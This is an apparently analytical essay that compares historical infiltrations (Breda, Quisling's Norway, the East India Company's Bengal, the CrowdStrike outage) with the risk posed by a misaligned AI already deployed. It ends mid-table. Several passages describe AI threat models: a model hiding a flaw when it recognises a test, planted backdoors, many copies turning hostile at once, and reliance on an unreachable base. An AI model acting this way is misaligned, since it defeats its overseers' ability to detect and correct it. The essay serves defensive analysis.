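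Seventy men could not have held Breda for long, but they only had to hold part of the castle until the army came. Even that was uncertain, because ice had jammed the castle's outer gate and the vanguard had to break in through a palisade beside the sluice. Meanwhile, townspeople tried to burn down the gate between the town and the castle, and the attackers drove them off with gunfire. The five Italian infantry companies and the cavalry might have joined the townspeople. Instead they broke open a town gate and fled, although many townspeople urged them to fight.

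The soldiers at Breda took about five days from first boarding the barge to leaving it. The peat hid them until the journey was over, so the garrison had only the few hours between midnight and the army's arrival to respond, rather than about five days. Deploying AI in advance would instead shorten the response time by removing the journey.

Even if the 300 men had stayed, a few hours might not have been enough for them to retake a moated castle in the dark. If the corporal had found the soldiers at the barrier, he would have gained at least nine hours, and the barge would have been trapped.

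### What a Greek manual advised

Defenders had been thinking about this kind of attack for nearly two thousand years. Aeneas Tacticus's *Poliorketika*, a handbook from about 350 BC on surviving sieges, discusses enemies inside the walls at length, including resident sympathisers, and several of its precautions deal with cargo.

One is to limit what can pass through at once. In his chapter *On Gate Keeping*, he recommends shutting every gate but one and opening only the small door in it, so that people enter one at a time. Opening the whole gate for carts is dangerous. A man named Python took Clazomenae by having carts of wine casks stop in the gateway to keep it open for mercenaries hiding nearby.

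Another is to have responsible people examine the cargo themselves. *The Smuggling of Arms* describes a plot in which customs officers opened cases of armour, inspected them and sealed them as clothing. The plotters brought in daggers inside ripe pumpkins, and their leader came in under a load of firewood. Aeneas therefore wants harbour officials to board vessels and check. The corporal at Breda did go on board, so boarding isn't enough if the inspector looks in the wrong place.

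Aeneas also says that the gatekeepers who do the checking should be suspicious by nature and have property and families in the city, so that they stand to lose if it falls. He wants magistrates to see to the bolts themselves because, as he relates in *Closing the Gates*, a treacherous sentry once poured sand into the socket so that the bolt would not drop.

In the same handbook, Aeneas recommends honouring merchants who import grain, oil or anything else the city lacks. A city under threat especially needs supplies, so he couldn't simply advise it to keep cargo out. His precautions were meant to limit the risk of letting it in.

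He also describes a city that defeated an enemy already inside it. When Thebans got into Plataea one night, the inhabitants realised that the Thebans were few and had grown careless, thinking they had won. Some of the authorities kept the Thebans talking about terms while the other citizens broke through the walls between their houses to gather unseen, blocked the streets with wagons and then attacked. The Plataeans won because they worked out how few they were facing and gained time to organise, neither of which the troops in Breda did.

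### How far an AI resembles the barge

The resemblance is closest at the point of entry. The garrison admitted the barge because it needed fuel, much as companies install AI because it is useful. Van Bergen's record of honest deliveries made the guards less curious, and a model that has worked well for a year will probably get less scrutiny than in its first week. A company trying out a model looks mainly at its work, as the corporal looked at the peat. Christiano's worry is that a system seeking influence would also do good work, and in that case checking the work more carefully would not help much. Limiting a system's permissions, like Aeneas's small door, is more promising because it reduces the harm the system can do even if every inspection has missed the problem.

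The comparison breaks down over where the danger comes from. Héraugières and his men were enemies before they boarded, and Maurice had sent them with a plan. A misaligned AI may not be part of anyone's plan. Its developers may have tried hard to build a loyal system and still not know what goals it ended up with. Even a perfect inspection at installation might find nothing, because the system could be harmless then and go wrong later, after further training or in a situation nobody had tested.

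An unintended flaw is harder to detect by some methods than a plot is, because there are no conspirators to question or letters to intercept. At Breda, many people knew about the plan, some of it had evidently leaked, and a good spy in The Hague might have saved the town.

But it also means that the supplier is on the defenders' side. Van Bergen tried to keep people away from the bottom of his barge, whereas an AI developer that had made an honest mistake would want to find it. The developer can examine the model's internal workings and share the results with customers, although a capable model that recognised a test might hide the problem.

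Someone could also plant a hostile AI on purpose. For example, an intelligence agency could train a hidden instruction into a model and arrange for a foreign ministry to adopt it. This would closely resemble Breda, because there would be a sender, a purpose and probably a plan for what came next. The ministry could protect itself to some extent by refusing models from suppliers it didn't trust. Virgil's Laocoön applied this rule when he told the Trojans, "I fear Greeks, even bearing gifts". But the rule wouldn't protect the ministry from a trusted supplier that didn't know its own model was hostile.

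The soldiers were also separate from the peat. A garrison that found them could have killed them and kept the fuel, so it would have lost only an afternoon's work by searching thoroughly. With a misaligned AI, the same system does the useful work and poses the danger. Unless its owners can retrain it, they have to give up the useful work to remove the danger.

Hiding was much harder for the soldiers than it would be for an AI. After less than three days in the barge they had to leave it for food and warmth, and some were complaining that Héraugières was leading them to slaughter. A deployed AI needs no food or warmth and could wait for years, as long as nobody replaced it. But the wait would also give its operators years to study it, whereas the garrison had only one afternoon to examine the barge.

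Finally, the men in the barge depended on an army outside. A single misaligned system without such support would be more like the Thebans in Plataea, who were dangerous for a night but could be beaten once people realised how few they were. The system would be much harder to beat if others joined in. These could be copies of the same model already installed in other organisations, so unlike Maurice's 4,600 men, they would not have to travel.

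## Fifth columns in Spain and Norway

A fifth column is a group of people already living in a country who secretly help its enemy. Unlike the soldiers at Breda, who had to get into the castle before they could attack it, a fifth column is inside from the start, as a deployed AI would be. Fifth columns frightened people badly in the 1930s and 1940s, so there is plenty of evidence about how defenders behave when they think the enemy is already among them.

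### Madrid, 1936

In the autumn of 1936, early in the Spanish Civil War, General Franco's Nationalists were closing in on Republican-held Madrid. One of their generals supposedly boasted that four columns of troops were marching on the city and that a fifth was waiting inside it. Most accounts credit Emilio Mola, but nobody has found the original remark. The earliest known mention is a secret telegram of 30 September from a German diplomat, who had heard that Franco said it. On 3 October the Communist politician Dolores Ibárruri attributed it to Mola in a Madrid newspaper, and other Republican papers soon named other generals. Madrid's defenders made the phrase famous. An Australian journalist claimed that Mola used it at a press conference on 28 October, but by then the Republican press had been printing it for more than three weeks.

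Madrid's jails then held about 5,000 political prisoners and captured rebel soldiers, and the Republicans feared having so many potential enemies behind their lines. Between 7 November and 4 December, as the Nationalists attacked, guards took prisoners away in 33 groups, telling most of them that they would be freed. Some groups reached another prison. Militiamen and soldiers shot the others outside the city, mainly at Paracuellos del Jarama. Most modern historians estimate that between 2,000 and 3,000 died, although a few have estimated about 1,000, and in 1977 a right-wing newspaper claimed 12,000. The shootings paused when the anarchist Melchor Rodríguez took charge of the prisons, resumed when he resigned and ended when he came back.

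The victims were already locked up, so killing them did nothing about Nationalist sympathisers who were still free. By late 1937, and possibly earlier, these included Manuel Matallana, a high-ranking Republican officer. In March 1939 he took part in a coup against the Republican prime minister, and Madrid surrendered that month. But the assault of 1936 had failed and the city had held out for more than two years, so any fifth column waiting there in 1936 did not deliver Madrid to the Nationalists.

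### Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940

Vidkun Quisling, a former Norwegian defence minister, led a small fascist party called Nasjonal Samling. In December 1939 he went secretly to Berlin and met Hitler twice. *9 April revised* (Borgersrud, 2014) describes Quisling's plan, in which German coal ships would carry soldiers into Norwegian ports, where they would stay hidden until he was ready to seize power. The soldiers would then arrest the king and the government, and Quisling would ask for help from a German fleet waiting nearby. The plan resembled the trick at Breda, on a national scale. After their first meeting, Hitler asked for a report on the prospects of invading Norway.

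The Germans eventually chose a more conventional plan, in which warships carried the first troops directly to the main ports. The ships began sailing on 7 April, so Norway had an approach phase of about two days, but neither the British nor the Norwegian government understood the warning in time. British aircraft saw some of the ships, but the Admiralty concluded that they were heading for the Atlantic. Britain had troops aboard ships, ready to land in Norway, and it took them off so that the navy could chase the Germans. On 8 April a Polish submarine sank a German transport, the *Rio de Janeiro*, off the Norwegian coast, and rescued soldiers said they were going to Bergen. Norway's government was preoccupied with mines that the British had laid in its waters that morning, and did not order mobilisation until the attack had begun.

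| Local time, 9 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:15 a.m. | German troops cross the Danish border. |
| About 4:20 a.m. | Oscarsborg, a fortress in the fjord below Oslo, fires on the leading German cruiser, *Blücher*, which later sinks. In Oslo, the German envoy delivers an ultimatum, which the government soon rejects. |
| 4:50 a.m. | A Danish platoon of 19 men begins a fight in which it holds up almost 200 Germans for half an hour. |
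| About 6 a.m. | The Danish king and government decide to give in. |
| About 7:30 a.m. | The Norwegian king, government and parliament leave Oslo by train. |
| Early afternoon | German troops who landed at the airport march into Oslo. |
| About 7:30 p.m. | Quisling announces on the radio that he has formed a government. |

Denmark gave in about two hours after the Germans crossed the border, although the order to stop fighting took longer to reach every unit. Sixteen Danes died. Norway fought for two months, with help from British, French and Polish troops, until its forces laid down their arms on 10 June.

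Denmark fell in a morning, while Norway lasted until June even though it had Quisling and Denmark had no equivalent. The comparison is not a fair test of what insiders can do, because Denmark is small and flat and has a land border with Germany.

### What the insiders contributed in Norway

Quisling launched his coup about six hours after German troops marched into Oslo, when they had already captured the capital. He ordered Colonel Hans Hiorth, a party member who commanded the regiment at Elverum, to arrest the king and government, but nobody arrested them. On 10 April the German envoy failed to persuade the king to accept Quisling as prime minister. The Germans replaced Quisling's government on 15 April. By then, according to Borgersrud, it had provoked stronger resistance. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, disliked Quisling, but the events support what he wrote in his diary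 on 18 April, that Germany would have got much further without Quisling.

Quisling might have been more useful as a source of information. Hans-Wilhelm Scheidt, a Nazi official who worked with him, wrote that May that Quisling had strongly advised against sailing past Oscarsborg. He had wanted the ships to land troops at smaller ports less than four hours from Oslo, while airborne troops seized the airfields to stop the government from escaping. The Germans sailed past Oscarsborg anyway and lost the *Blücher* and their chance of capturing the king and ministers. Scheidt was writing after people had criticised the operation, so he had a motive to make Quisling look wise. Some of the Germans' information was out of date. At Narvik, a destroyer wasted time attacking a shore battery whose guns the Norwegians had moved to Bergen.

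Secrecy made it hard for the Germans to use their sympathisers. Hitler's liaison officer asked whether Quisling's party could supply guides at the landing places. Scheidt said yes, but expected no more than two at each. He wasn't allowed to tell Quisling exactly when or where the landings would be, so nobody could prepare the guides.

Merchant ships gave the Germans more practical help. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Scandinavian Prelude September 1939 to 8 April 1940 Part I*, the first 9,000 men travelled in warships and most of their equipment went in merchant vessels, some of which had to leave early to arrive on time. The tanker *Jan Wellem* reached Narvik to refuel the warships, but *German order of battle* lists another tanker and two supply ships that Norwegian or British vessels stopped on the way there. With only one tanker, the ten German destroyers at Narvik could not refuel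 quickly enough to leave before the British trapped them, and by 13 April Germany had lost all ten.

*Operation Weserübung*, an account named after the invasion's German code name, says that freighters already in Stavanger, Narvik and Trondheim also had troops hidden in their holds. Borgersrud mentions only supplies and equipment aboard. Quisling's December proposal did include hidden soldiers, so the claim may come from confusing his proposal with what happened.

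The invasion on 9 April therefore depended almost entirely on the fleet and the aircraft. Quisling's greatest contribution had come four months earlier, when he helped interest Hitler in an invasion that the German navy already wanted.

Historians disagree about whether Quisling had a part in the final plan. Magne Skodvin, whose work long dominated the subject in Norway, thought that Scheidt and his colleagues had arranged the coup on their own initiative and presented Hitler with the result. Borgersrud argues that Hitler was keeping Quisling in reserve in case the government refused to cooperate. He cites a German planning note of January 1940, under which the government was to be replaced with willing local leaders if it resisted. He also cites the German commander's testimony in 1945 that the envoy had received a special order from Hitler to install Quisling.

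Borgersrud makes a stronger case that Skodvin underestimated Quisling's support in the army. Of the 648 Norwegian officers above the rank of lieutenant serving on 9 April, at least 14%, or about 90, belonged to Nasjonal Samling or had recently done so. Borgersrud puts Quisling's following among officers at just over 40%, but that figure includes men who joined the party or took government posts after the Germans arrived. It shows how many would work with an occupier, not how many would have helped it invade. Even 90 well-placed officers could have done great damage if they had acted together, but there is little sign that they did.

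### De Jong's search for the German fifth column

Many people at the time believed that secret helpers had won these campaigns for Germany. *The Fifth Column in World War II* (Loeffel, 2015) found that British newspapers gave the fifth column as much coverage in 1940 as the Blitzkrieg, Germany's fast-moving style of attack. Australian papers ran nearly twice as many articles on the fifth column. On 16 May the Dutch foreign minister said that thousands of German parachutists had landed dressed as priests, nuns or nurses, a story that was almost certainly a deliberate fiction, according to Weapons and Warfare. Lone Sentry, a site that reproduces wartime documents, has a list of fifth-column feats. It includes disabling mines in the fjord below Oslo to give German ships easy access to the harbour, but the *Blücher* had sunk in that fjord.

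The Dutch historian Louis de Jong published the first thorough investigation of these stories in 1953. He compared what the invaded peoples had believed with what he could establish afterwards from sources that included German planning documents and parliamentary inquiries. His findings varied by country:

- **Countries with large ethnic German populations**, such as Poland, had some real fifth-column activity. Loeffel summarises it as limited and uncoordinated.
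- **The Netherlands** had isolated cases of help, but no large-scale treachery.
- **Denmark** had been the subject of rumours that a minister was a traitor. A parliamentary inquiry did not support them.
- **France** had been the subject of many stories, but de Jong found no mention of a fifth column in the German plans for the campaign.

De Jong accepted that more had happened than he could prove. But he argued that even if one multiplied the known cases to allow for this, the result would look nothing like the fifth column of popular belief, which was everywhere and involved in everything.

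The historian Jan Romein objected that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened. Vlekke (1954), reviewing the book, agreed in principle but thought de Jong had already allowed for this. But he complained that de Jong always gave suspects the benefit of the doubt and had relied on Nazi publications to describe how Poles reacted to the Germans among them. He also pointed out that witnesses at the Dutch inquiry often answered only the exact question put to them, partly to avoid getting others into trouble. Such an inquiry could easily have missed scattered acts of treachery, but it was much less likely to miss a large organised network, and Vlekke accepted that de Jong had disproved the existence of one.

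One of the real cases shows how useful a few insiders could be. Early on 10 May 1940, a small group that included Dutch Nazis, some of them disguised as Dutch military police, captured the railway bridge at Gennep before its guards could blow it up. A German armoured train and a troop train then crossed the bridge and passed through the next Dutch defensive line. Similar tricks at other bridges mostly failed. Like the men at Breda, the group at Gennep mattered because a much larger force was ready to follow.

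Blaming the fifth column also hid the ordinary reasons for defeat. According to *May days 1940*, a page from the KB, the Dutch national library, people for years explained the defeat largely through stories about traitors and German misconduct. De Jong's later history of the war shocked the country by describing how badly equipped and trained the Dutch army had been.

### What the false alarms cost

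By the spring of 1940, British tribunals had examined about 73,000 Germans and Austrians in Britain and judged some 66,000 of them to be no danger. Most of these were refugees from the Nazis. After Germany's victories that spring, the government interned many of them anyway, along with thousands of Italians, and by the summer it was holding about 27,000 people. It shipped some overseas, and on 2 July a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, which was taking internees to Canada, killing more than 800 people.

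The United States went further. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Secretary of the Navy said that the most effective fifth-column work of the war had been done in Hawaii, "with the exception of Norway". A mistaken belief about Norway thus helped make a false claim about Hawaii plausible. In 1942 the government began removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and eventually confined about 120,000, two-thirds of them American citizens. A federal commission later found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans or Japanese residents on the coast. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded $20,000 to each survivor.

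Hawaii had no mass internment, although a fifth column, had one existed, could have done the most harm there because of the naval base. People of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of the population, and the islands could not have functioned without their labour, so the authorities interned only 1 or 2 percent of them. The government carried out mass internment on the mainland, where it could manage without the people it locked up.

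Even a careful search would have picked out mostly innocent people, because real agents were so rare. As a made-up example, suppose that 70 of 70,000 foreigners are enemy agents, and that investigators correctly identify 90% of the agents but wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. They will catch 63 agents and accuse about 3,500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of their suspects will be guilty. Actual wartime suspicion was much less accurate. In Australia, where Loeffel says nobody discovered a fifth column, people suspected Jewish refugees and Jehovah's Witnesses of working for the Nazis, and one worried citizen reported the Victorian police.

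### Whether this applies to software

These cases suggest that insiders mainly help by making an outside attack faster or easier, and achieve little without one. The same may not be true of AI, because human insiders depended on an army for reasons that may not apply to software. Quisling had few sympathisers, and the Germans couldn't brief them without risking a leak. A widely used AI model could have thousands of copies already deployed, and if they shared a flaw they could turn hostile at the same time without any briefing. So it may not be enough for defenders to concentrate on whoever is trying to use the AI, such as a hostile government that has planted instructions in a model.

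Quisling also failed because people wouldn't obey him. He could tell Hiorth to arrest the king but couldn't force him to do it. An AI that can only advise officials also depends on their cooperation, but one with permission to run the equipment itself doesn't need anyone's. Requiring a person to approve its most dangerous actions would let that person refuse, as Hiorth could, but this works only if they review each request carefully.

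The difficulty of knowing whom to suspect applies less to AI, because software is far easier to investigate than people. Engineers can copy a suspect model, test the copy thousands of times on an isolated machine and compare its behaviour with the original's records. In the example of the 70 agents, each foreigner needed a separate investigation, but if a company runs 1,000 identical copies of a model, evidence of a hidden flaw in one is evidence about them all. Tests can still miss a flaw, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested. A company that uses many different models, each adapted to its own job, would also still have to search for a few bad ones among many good ones.

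Mistakes about software are also easier to undo. A company that wrongly switches off a model can usually restart it the same day, whereas the Republicans' shooting of prisoners at Paracuellos was irreversible. That is a good reason to act sooner, on weaker evidence than would justify locking anyone up. But a false alarm about a model with 1,000 copies could stop work in 1,000 places at once.

Hawaii suggests that managers may respond to that cost by switching off only the systems they can easily do without, even though a misaligned AI could do the most harm in an essential role. They could also repeat the Dutch mistake by blaming a rogue model for a failure caused by careless permissions or poor backups, which would leave those weaknesses in place.

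## A trading company that became a ruler: Bengal, 1756 to 1765

Like Quisling, the English East India Company was an insider, but it had its own army. The usual picture of a conqueror arriving from outside fits it badly, because by 1756 this London trading firm had been doing business in Bengal, in the east of the Indian subcontinent, for more than a century. By 1765 it held the right to tax about 20 million people there.

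### The Company before 1756

Queen Elizabeth I gave the Company its charter in 1600, with a monopoly on English trade in Asia. In Bengal it mostly bought textiles to sell in Europe. At the end of the seventeenth century it acquired three villages on the Hooghly river, which grew into Calcutta, and began building Fort William to protect them. Bengal was officially a province of the Mughal Empire, and in 1717 the emperor let the Company trade there without paying customs duties, for a small yearly payment. As the empire weakened, the provincial governor, or nawab, came to rule Bengal more or less independently.

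The Company's employees also traded on their own account. *The Origins of British Empire in India* (Marshall, 1996) explains that they brought little money from Britain and relied heavily on loans from Indians. They claimed the Company's exemption from duties for their private goods, which cost the nawab revenue, and they meddled in trades he had reserved for other merchants. Indian merchants, artisans and labourers moved to Calcutta in huge numbers. Europeans guessed that its population exceeded 100,000 by mid-century, probably a gross exaggeration. The nawab welcomed his subjects' growing wealth, but he couldn't reach wealth held in a foreign enclave.

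It is hard to say how much Bengal depended on all this. The Company paid for its textiles partly in imported silver, and the French and Dutch companies were buying there too. But an Indian banking family, the Jagat Seths, managed the nawab's finances, and British private traders needed Indian credit. Some historians think the British already had a commanding role in the economy, while others think they mattered little until they seized power. Marshall calls the size of their share uncertain and contentious. Either way, Bengal could probably have managed without the British in 1756, though some of its merchants would have lost a great deal.

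### From expulsion to the right to tax

The table gives the main events. Sepoys were Indian soldiers whom the Company paid and trained in European drill. The Company's troop numbers at Plassey and Buxar come from Marshall, and other counts are somewhat higher. The figures for the Indian armies are rough.

| Date | What happened | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1756 | The new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captures Calcutta | 30,000–50,000 men against 1,000 at most |
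| 16 October 1756 | A relief force sails from Madras, the Company's base in south-east India | About 900 Europeans and 1,500 sepoys, with warships |
| 2 January 1757 | The relief force retakes Calcutta | |
| 9 February 1757 | The nawab signs a treaty restoring the Company's privileges | |
| 23 June 1757 | The Company defeats the nawab at Plassey, and Mir Jafar replaces him | 900 Europeans and 2,000 sepoys against about 50,000 |
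| October 1760 | The Company replaces Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim | |
| July 1763 | The Company goes to war with Mir Qasim and restores Mir Jafar | 3,000–5,000 against about 25,000 |
| October 1764 | The Company defeats Mir Qasim and his allies at Buxar | 850 Europeans and 5,300 sepoys against about 40,000 |
| August 1765 | The emperor grants the Company the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes | |

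Siraj ud-Daulah attacked because the Company had strengthened its fortifications without his permission and then rejected his ultimatum. When the British returned, he marched on Calcutta a second time. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, offered peace. According to an extract in HuffPost India from Sudeep Chakravarti's book on Plassey, the nawab replied politely and kept marching. He made peace a few days later, partly because he feared an Afghan attack from the other direction.

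In March the British captured Chandernagore, the main French settlement in Bengal, which deprived the nawab of a likely ally. They then agreed with Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, that he would become nawab and pay them a large sum in return. The Jagat Seths backed the plan. According to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, the historian William Dalrymple calls Plassey a "palace coup" and says that Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to remove the nawab. At the battle, Mir Jafar and his fellow plotters kept a large part of the nawab's army out of the fighting, and fewer than 30 men were killed on the British side.

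Mir Qasim put up a harder fight. He moved his capital up the Ganges, farther from Calcutta, and trained troops in European methods. When the Company's men refused to pay duties on their private trade, he abolished the duties for everyone so that Indian merchants could compete on equal terms. After the Company drove him out of Bengal, he allied with the emperor, Shah Alam II, and the ruler of the neighbouring state of Awadh. The Company defeated the allies at Buxar but lost nearly 300 men killed.

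### What being inside was worth

William Watts, the Company's representative at the nawab's court, did the most to turn its presence in Bengal into political power. He knew which courtiers had grievances, and he had the money to bribe others. His French counterpart, Jean Law, also paid bribes, but he could afford only men the British didn't particularly want, according to the historian Sushil Chaudhury in *The Road to Plassey*, The Daily Star's excerpt from a 1998 paper.

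Even so, the British knew less than one might expect after a century in the country. Clive had never met Mir Jafar. On 19 June, four days before the battle, Clive complained that he had heard very little from him, and on 21 June he still didn't know whether Mir Jafar would fight, stay neutral or betray him. Watts expected the plotters to "stand neutral, and wait the event of a battle", so that they could claim a share of a victory or deny everything after a defeat. The directors in London knew far less. The Daily Star (2022), in an essay on Plassey, repeats a story that one of them asked whether "Sir Roger Dowler", meaning Siraj ud-Daulah, was really a baronet.

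The Company also gained supporters through credit. Indians who had lent money to British traders would be repaid only if those traders stayed in business, and merchants who had moved to Calcutta had their homes and warehouses there. Marshall thinks private trade helped bind Indian merchants near the coast to the British. An army that had just landed would have had no such supporters and would have needed months to identify potential ones.

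The nawab needed the people he suspected. In June 1757 people were talking openly about the conspiracy. He dismissed Mir Jafar from his post around 9 June, and his loyal officers urged him to go further and strike at once. Others at court, some of them in the plot, told him he couldn't fight the British without a united army, and he made peace with Mir Jafar instead. Both men swore on the Koran, the nawab to spare Mir Jafar's life and Mir Jafar to fight for him to the last drop of his blood. One of the nawab's most trusted ministers was ill, possibly from poison, and Law thought this had left the nawab with nobody to rely on. Law also thought the British would probably not have dared to advance if the nawab had arrested the leading conspirators.

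Law was a Frenchman whose own position had just collapsed, so he had reason to blame the nawab. But the British committee in Calcutta reasoned in much the same way on 11 June. It decided to march immediately, because if the nawab discovered the plot and killed Mir Jafar, the Company would have to face the whole country alone. The nawab already knew enough to act, but he held back because arresting Mir Jafar might have split his army just before a battle.

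### A base the nawab could not reach

Siraj ud-Daulah noticed the threat from the Company within weeks of taking power and threw it out of Calcutta. The expulsion was quick and took little effort by military standards. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument about prior deployment, which implies that he would have noticed the threat too late.

It failed because the Company also had Madras. The nawab had no navy that could threaten a port at the other end of the Bay of Bengal, and Europeans controlled the sea in between. Refugees from Calcutta waited on ships down the river until help came. The fleet recaptured the city more than six months after it fell and 78 days after setting sail. The nawab therefore did get an approach phase, but he could not use it to attack Madras, where the fleet came from.

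Madras had troops to spare because the Company had been fighting the French in southern India. Before the 1740s, the Company kept only a few hundred soldiers at each of its main settlements. In 1747, after the fighting began, it asked the British government for warships. The government sent ships and regiments, and the Company recruited many more men of its own, including sepoys. By 1756 it could send an army to Bengal, which it could hardly have done 15 years earlier.

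The Company had been in Bengal for generations without conquering anything, so its presence there probably doesn't explain the conquest by itself. Its trade gave no sign of what was coming either, since its exports had fluctuated around the same level since the 1720s. Its position in Bengal changed much less than its military strength did. Dalrymple says in a Daily Beast interview, *William Dalrymple's The Anarchy about the East India Company*, that the Company had overwhelming military superiority for only about 30 years, from the 1750s to the 1780s. Marshall agrees that the new European-style armies were devastating at first and that Indian states soon began to catch up. With the same warehouses, friends and debts but without those soldiers, the Company would probably have stayed out of Bengal after 1756 or returned on the nawab's terms.

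### Whether anyone planned it

Marshall argues that the conquests were "neither planned nor directed from Britain". The directors in London ordered that the Company's forces be used only for defence and repeatedly warned employees to stay out of Indian politics, because they expected wars to lose money. But letters took so long to arrive that men in Calcutta and Madras decided for themselves. They wanted trading concessions, grants of revenue and money for themselves. After Plassey the army and navy each had about £275,000 to share out, on top of large personal payments to commanders such as Clive. Clive raised the idea of ruling Bengal in a letter of 1759, but Marshall thinks he didn't seriously plan it until 1765, when the nawab's government had already fallen apart.

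Chaudhury rejected this picture of opportunism. In his view the British engineered the plot of 1757 and had to keep persuading half-hearted courtiers to stick to it. On 19 June Clive, doubting Mir Jafar, wrote that he might instead ally after the rains with the Marathas (a rival power in western and central India), a local raja or the emperor's chief minister in Delhi. Chaudhury concluded that the British meant to depose the nawab with or without Mir Jafar. According to the publisher's description of his *Prelude to Empire* at Exotic India Art, he argued that they sought conquest as a way to rescue the private trade of the Company's employees, which had run into a severe crisis in the late 1740s and early 1750s.

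The letters show that Clive wanted the nawab gone but wasn't willing to try it alone. He told the committee that he wouldn't cross the river unless Mir Jafar joined him. The Daily Star's essay points out that courtiers were already conspiring against Siraj ud-Daulah before Clive reached Bengal, so it is hard to credit the British with the whole idea.

The two historians are partly answering different questions. Chaudhury has good evidence that British officials worked hard to bring about a coup, but it covers only a few weeks in 1757. Marshall is explaining how a trading firm ended up governing a province eight years later, and nothing in the letters of June 1757 shows that anyone was aiming at that. The coup may well have led to Company rule that the officials behind it had not planned.

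Historians also disagree about whether the Company counts as an insider. Marshall (2019), in *A Historian and his Times*, an essay written after Chaudhury's death, contrasts him with C. A. Bayly, who wrote that economic and social change had drawn Indian money and expertise into "partnership with the alien invader". Chaudhury thought Bengal had no crisis before Plassey and that the British were an alien force who took it by an armed coup. If he was right, Bengal looks more like Norway in 1940, an invasion by sea with some help at court. The loans and the growth of Calcutta suggest that Bayly was at least partly right, but the ships from Madras suggest that the partnership had limits.

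### Power by grant

The diwani was a Mughal office whose holder collected a province's taxes and ran its civil administration. By granting it to the Company, Shah Alam II gave the Company a place in the existing government without abolishing any part of it. A nawab still sat in Murshidabad, the capital. The Company kept using the old tax contractors and bankers, and did not decide to act openly as Bengal's administrator until 1772.

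The emperor had just lost a war to the Company, so he had little choice about the grant. Globeistan's *The East India Company*, a reposted essay, calls it "an act of involuntary privatisation". But earlier nawabs had already given away much of what he signed over. After Plassey the Company agreed to defend Bengal, and the nawabs paid by assigning it more and more of their revenue. Mir Qasim ceded three districts when he took the throne. To get rid of the Company, a nawab now had to get rid of the troops who protected him, and each new assignment left him less money to hire others.

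The grant also made the Company very hard to remove. It brought in about £3 million a year, which paid for the army that enforced tax collection. The Company stopped importing silver and bought Bengal's textiles with Bengal's own money. In 1772, after a famine had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, the Company ran out of cash. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year because so much of Britain's public credit depended on it. Parliament also passed a law to regulate the Company, but the Crown took over its Indian territories only in 1858, after a huge uprising, as Dalrymple recounts in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*.

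### The comparison with AI

Several people have compared the Company with AI or with the firms that make it. In a podcast remark that appears in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, Patel worries about AIs "playing us off each other", as the Company did with India's provinces. The comparison fits southern India, where the British and French backed rival claimants to the same throne, and Watts's work at the nawab's court. Dalrymple compares the Company with technology companies and their political power, so his comparison concerns their owners more than their models.

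Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises the political scientist Allison Stanger's argument that AI firms are repeating the Company's gradual colonisation at a faster pace. (Roughly) Daily quotes her essay's claim that few people at the time noticed the change. That may be true of Britain, but Siraj ud-Daulah noticed it and sent an army against the Company.

The closest parallel is probably the nawabs' dependence on the Company's troops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that people could lose control of AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and that a country that removed AI from its armed forces would risk its own security. Mir Jafar was in that position from 1757. The Company didn't need to deceive him, because he depended on its troops even though he could see what it was doing. But the decisions in Bengal were not all small or sensible, and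 the Company made several of its gains in battle.

The process was also slow, taking nine years from the fall of Calcutta to the diwani. Bengal's rulers could watch all of it and had time to respond, but the Company grew stronger during those years. At Buxar it had about twice as many soldiers as at Plassey, and Bengal's own revenue was helping to pay for them. An AI takeover that went the same way would leave people plenty of time, but they would do best to respond early, while they could still manage without the system.

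The counterpart to Madras is anywhere else that copies of a model are running. A ministry that deletes the model from its own computers while those copies keep running has done roughly what the nawab did in June 1756. The copies would usually be on the developer's machines, and the developer could switch them off, whereas nobody in Madras wanted to help the nawab. The ministry would be in real trouble only if neither it nor the developer could reach the copies. Karnofsky thinks AIs would need a safe base of this kind.

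## A faulty update to software already installed: CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. This was an accident, with no attacker or misaligned AI. The East India Company's rise in Bengal took nine years, but this harm needed no approach phase because customers had already installed CrowdStrike's program and let it run at the most trusted level of Windows.

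### Why customers gave the program deep access

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs on each machine, tracks which programs start and which files they change, and can block activity that looks malicious. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the computer.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security firms want their software to run in the kernel. A program there can see the whole system, and it can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary applications do. It is also hard to disable, even for a malicious insider with administrator rights. But Windows can't simply restart a failed part of the kernel as it would an ordinary application, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

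Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike also wanted to be able to change what the sensor looked for, which it did by updating either the sensor's code or its detection rules. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules, which the company treated as data rather than code, skipped those stages, and customers couldn't delay them. The faulty file contained detection rules. Falcon also uses machine-learning models, but they had nothing to do with the crash.

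### What went wrong

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an error in a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels that programs on a computer use to exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 values that a rule could check, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look it up.

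On 19 July a new rule required a specific 21st value. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike checked each file before release with a program that was also written for 21 values, so the file passed.

The table follows the dates in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), with all times in UTC.

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
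| 28 February 2024 | The sensor version with the miscount becomes available to all customers |
| 5 March | The new feature passes a stress test, and CrowdStrike releases the first rule that uses it |
| 8–24 April | Three more rules go out and work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
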